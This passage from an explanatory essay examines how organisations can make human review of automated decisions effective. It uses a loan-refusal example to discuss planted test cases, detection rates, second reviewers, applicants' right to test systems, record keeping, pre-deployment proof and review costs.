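Writing reasons for 1,000 refusals would take about 83 hours at five minutes each, and cost about €3,300 at €40 an hour. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases would cost about €330, and reviewers would not know in advance which cases those were. The obvious risk is that reviewers would use standard phrases, especially now that a language model can write a plausible reason in seconds.

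### Planting known mistakes

None of these techniques measures how many mistakes reviewers catch. An organisation can measure this by planting cases that it knows to be wrong. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. The software inserts realistic images of weapons or other threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then shows screeners whether they noticed them. This tests screeners and keeps them alert, although the EDPS gives no figures for how much detection improves.

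The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. Under the checklist, the exercise must not affect real people. A lender should therefore use invented or old applications and never send out the results.

Suppose the lender prepares 50 applications that its software wrongly refuses, each with enough evidence in the file to reveal the mistake. It mixes them with 2,500 real refusals, so that planted mistakes remain rare. The reviewers catch 20. The estimated detection rate is

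c = 20/50 = 40%,

and its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 14 percentage points.

The true rate is therefore probably between 26% and 54%. A regulator could reject a claim by the lender that its reviewers catch 80% of such mistakes, but not a claim that they catch 50%. The result describes the team rather than individual reviewers, since ten reviewers would see only five planted cases each. Halving the margin of error would take 200 planted cases.

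A reviewer who reversed refusals at random could also catch 20 out of 50. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten scientific papers, and acknowledges that this method does not measure false alarms. The lender can measure false alarms by also planting refusals it knows are right. The table assumes that 10% of real refusals are wrong and uses the formula for net corrections.

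| Right refusals reversed in the test | Wrong refusals fixed per 1,000 | Right refusals spoiled per 1,000 | Net corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 40 | 18 | +22 |
| 10 of 100 | 40 | 90 | −50 |
| 40 of 100 | 40 | 360 | −320 |

With a detection rate of 40%, review does more good than harm only if reviewers reverse fewer than 4.4% of correct refusals. Even the first result does not prove that the true rate is below 4.4%, because two reversals in 100 are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. The lender would need a sample of several hundred correct refusals to be reasonably sure.

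Planted cases can also reveal why reviewers fail, if reviewers record a decision before they see the system's output. Suppose reviewers wrongly refused 30 applicants but had initially approved 15 of them. Deference caused those 15 mistakes, and hiding the output for longer might help. If they had refused all 30 from the start, they needed more time, better training or clearer evidence.

The test also gives a rough estimate of how often the system is wrong, which the lender otherwise struggles to measure. If reviewers found 40 confirmed mistakes among the 2,500 real refusals, and caught real mistakes at the same 40% rate, there were about 100 mistakes in total, or 4% of refusals. The total could be anywhere from about 75 to 150, allowing only for the margin of error in the detection rate.

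All of this depends on the planted mistakes being as hard to notice as real ones. A lender that wanted a good result could plant obvious errors, so a regulator should supply the cases or at least select them. Some should involve missing information. In the test of AI reviewers, some of the errors were deletions, such as the removal of a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The lender could remove a page from a bank statement and see whether anyone asks for it. But planted cases can't measure how often reviewers catch mistakes that leave no trace in the file, such as a false bureau entry when the lender never receives the bureau's records.

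At 20 minutes per file, reviewing 50 wrong and 100 right refusals takes 50 hours and costs €2,000, plus the work of preparing the files. This is cheap for a large lender and produces better evidence than an override rate.

### Second reviewers, samples and working conditions

The EDPS also recommends that two people examine important decisions. They can work one after the other, or separately without knowing what the other decided. Working separately protects better against shared deference. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of wrong refusals and reverses 2% of right ones, their mistakes are independent, and either can reverse a refusal. Together they catch 64% of wrong refusals and reverse about 4% of right ones. Per 1,000 refusals, the net gain in correct decisions rises from 22 to 28, for twice the cost. The second reviewer adds nothing if both follow the software.

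A cheaper option is to review a sample of decisions. The EDPS warns that this usually happens after the decisions have taken effect and does not protect people outside the sample. Sampling is more useful for finding faults that affect many people than for correcting one person's record.

Several items on the EDPS checklist address why reviewers stop looking. They include a maximum workload per shift, rotation between tasks, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts who had been frustrated by checking every answer preferred to look for known weaknesses of the AI or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI decided, contribute meaningfully, and have contact with other overseers. Neither source tests whether these changes help reviewers catch more mistakes, but the Polish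 and Cigna cases suggest that other remedies will achieve little unless reviewers have enough time and are free to disagree.

### A right to test the system

Remedies inside the organisation depend on its willingness to find mistakes. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting the affected person look for them herself. Within 30 days of a refusal, she could request access to a test version of the system, then change the inputs and see how the result changes, without seeing the model's internal workings. The organisation would have to keep the version that made the decision. If the result changed enough, she would be entitled to an appeal with an explanation of the difference.

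In Stewart's example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 threshold. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

The loan applicant could enter zero missed payments and see her score rise from 570 to 610. This solves the problem of lenders choosing which counterfactual to disclose, because she chooses it herself. She would still have to know or suspect that the bureau had recorded a missed payment, and then prove that she had paid. A reviewer could use the same tool, with less risk to trade secrets.

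To support the proposal, Stewart analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the 120 that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with one of 11 for people who obtained none. For those with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to their success rate.

These figures are weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had this right. Stewart says they almost certainly reflect selection, partly because lawyers decline cases they cannot prove. The coding probably adds to the effect. Stewart, who coded every case alone, treated borderline cases as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such claimants are likely to have stronger cases anyway.

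Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests to stop people from copying or gaming a system. The limit might protect a complex model, but three tests would reveal the toy lender's entire formula. An organisation could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers did with emissions tests. To prevent this, Stewart proposes unannounced inspections and penalties.

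The cost of the infrastructure is uncertain, but Stewart estimates that it would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system, based on what companies pay to handle credit disputes and data requests. Many people would also need help deciding what to test. Stewart suggests standard sets of automated tests, plain-language reports and publicly funded testing services.

### Records of the whole process

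Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations keep records from the planning of a system through to its effects on people. They base this on English administrative law, in which judges examine how an official reached a decision as well as the result. Records can show why an organisation bought a model and what its reviewer read, which testing the model cannot. Organisations sometimes hide this information deliberately, but they may also fail to record it because nobody realises it will matter.

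Useful records for the refused loan would include the bureau entry behind the score, its date and source, the version of the formula, and the documents the reviewer opened. A later reviewer could then trace the missed payment to the bureau. A regulator could compare review times and overrides across the lender's cases.

The proposal makes mistakes easier to trace, but somebody still has to look for them, and keeping more records is not always better. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation can bury the relevant facts in too much information, and that indiscriminate logging raises concerns about privacy and surveillance. Reviewers might also become more cautious about disagreeing if managers can track every click.

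### Proof before deployment

Green proposes that public agencies prove that human review works before they start using an algorithm. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be prohibited however well humans supervised them. For the rest, the agency would consider how accurate, fair and transparent the algorithm is, and how much the decision depends on individual judgement. Green accepts that a reliable algorithm applying clear rules could decide largely alone, because too much human involvement might make the results worse.

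The agency would then test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The agency could go ahead only if the tests suggested that the algorithm improved decisions and that staff could oversee it, and would have to keep monitoring the staff and the algorithm afterwards. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

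This would shift the burden of proof from critics, who usually have to show that reviewers are rubber-stamping, to the agency, which would have to show in advance that reviewers can do the job. None of the oversight policies Green surveyed required such tests.

Tests before deployment cannot reproduce years of routine or pressure from managers, so a good result might not last. Agencies could repeat the test later with planted cases. Green's proposal covers only government, but regulators could demand similar evidence from lenders and employers. Public approval is harder to extend to private companies, since elected councils don't decide which credit score a bank buys.

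### Complaining together

People who pool their results may discover biases that they could not see in any single file. Stewart proposes ways for people to share test results, refer patterns to regulators and bring joint claims.

Collective complaints also help people who would never complain alone, because a successful group claim could change the procedure for everyone. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can already ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, and one did so for the French drivers against Uber.

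Collective complaints can force an organisation to repair its system or its review procedure, but a person with an error in her record still needs a reviewer who can correct it. The Uber fine came four years after the end of the period it covered, and someone who needs a loan this month cannot wait that long. A group claim may also never address an error that affects only one person.

### Whether effective review costs too much

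Organisations automate decisions largely to save staff time, and careful review reduces that saving. If review takes as long as deciding without the software, the software saves no time. In Los Angeles, the research assistants who checked debt cases carefully took 14.1 minutes on each, compared with four minutes for the court. For 30,000 requests a year, the difference is about 5,000 hours.

How serious this is depends mainly on how many cases need review. Suppose a lender receives 3,000 applications a year and a loan officer needs 30 minutes to decide each one. Full automation would save 1,500 hours, or €60,000 at €40 an hour. Suppose also that the software refuses 1,000 applicants, as in the earlier estimate of the cost of informed review.

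| What a person reviews, at 20 minutes each | Cost | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 applications | €40,000 | 67% |
| All 1,000 refusals | €13,300 | 22% |
| 50 contested refusals | €670 | 1% |

These invented figures leave out the cost of the software, but a lender that reviews complaints properly could add a random sample and some planted cases and still keep most of the saving. The Los Angeles trial suggests that better tools may also reduce the cost of review.

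The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the organisation should fix the underlying problems before putting it into use. In that case, expensive review is a sign that the system is not ready. The overall saving may also be smaller than the lender's accounts show, because they leave out what applicants lose when they are wrongly refused.

The objection is stronger when an organisation makes a very large number of decisions with little at stake in each. Reviewing every case carefully would be wasteful, and approving each one in five seconds would protect nobody. The organisation would do better to admit that the software decides, and to spend the money on accurate records and a proper review for people who ask.
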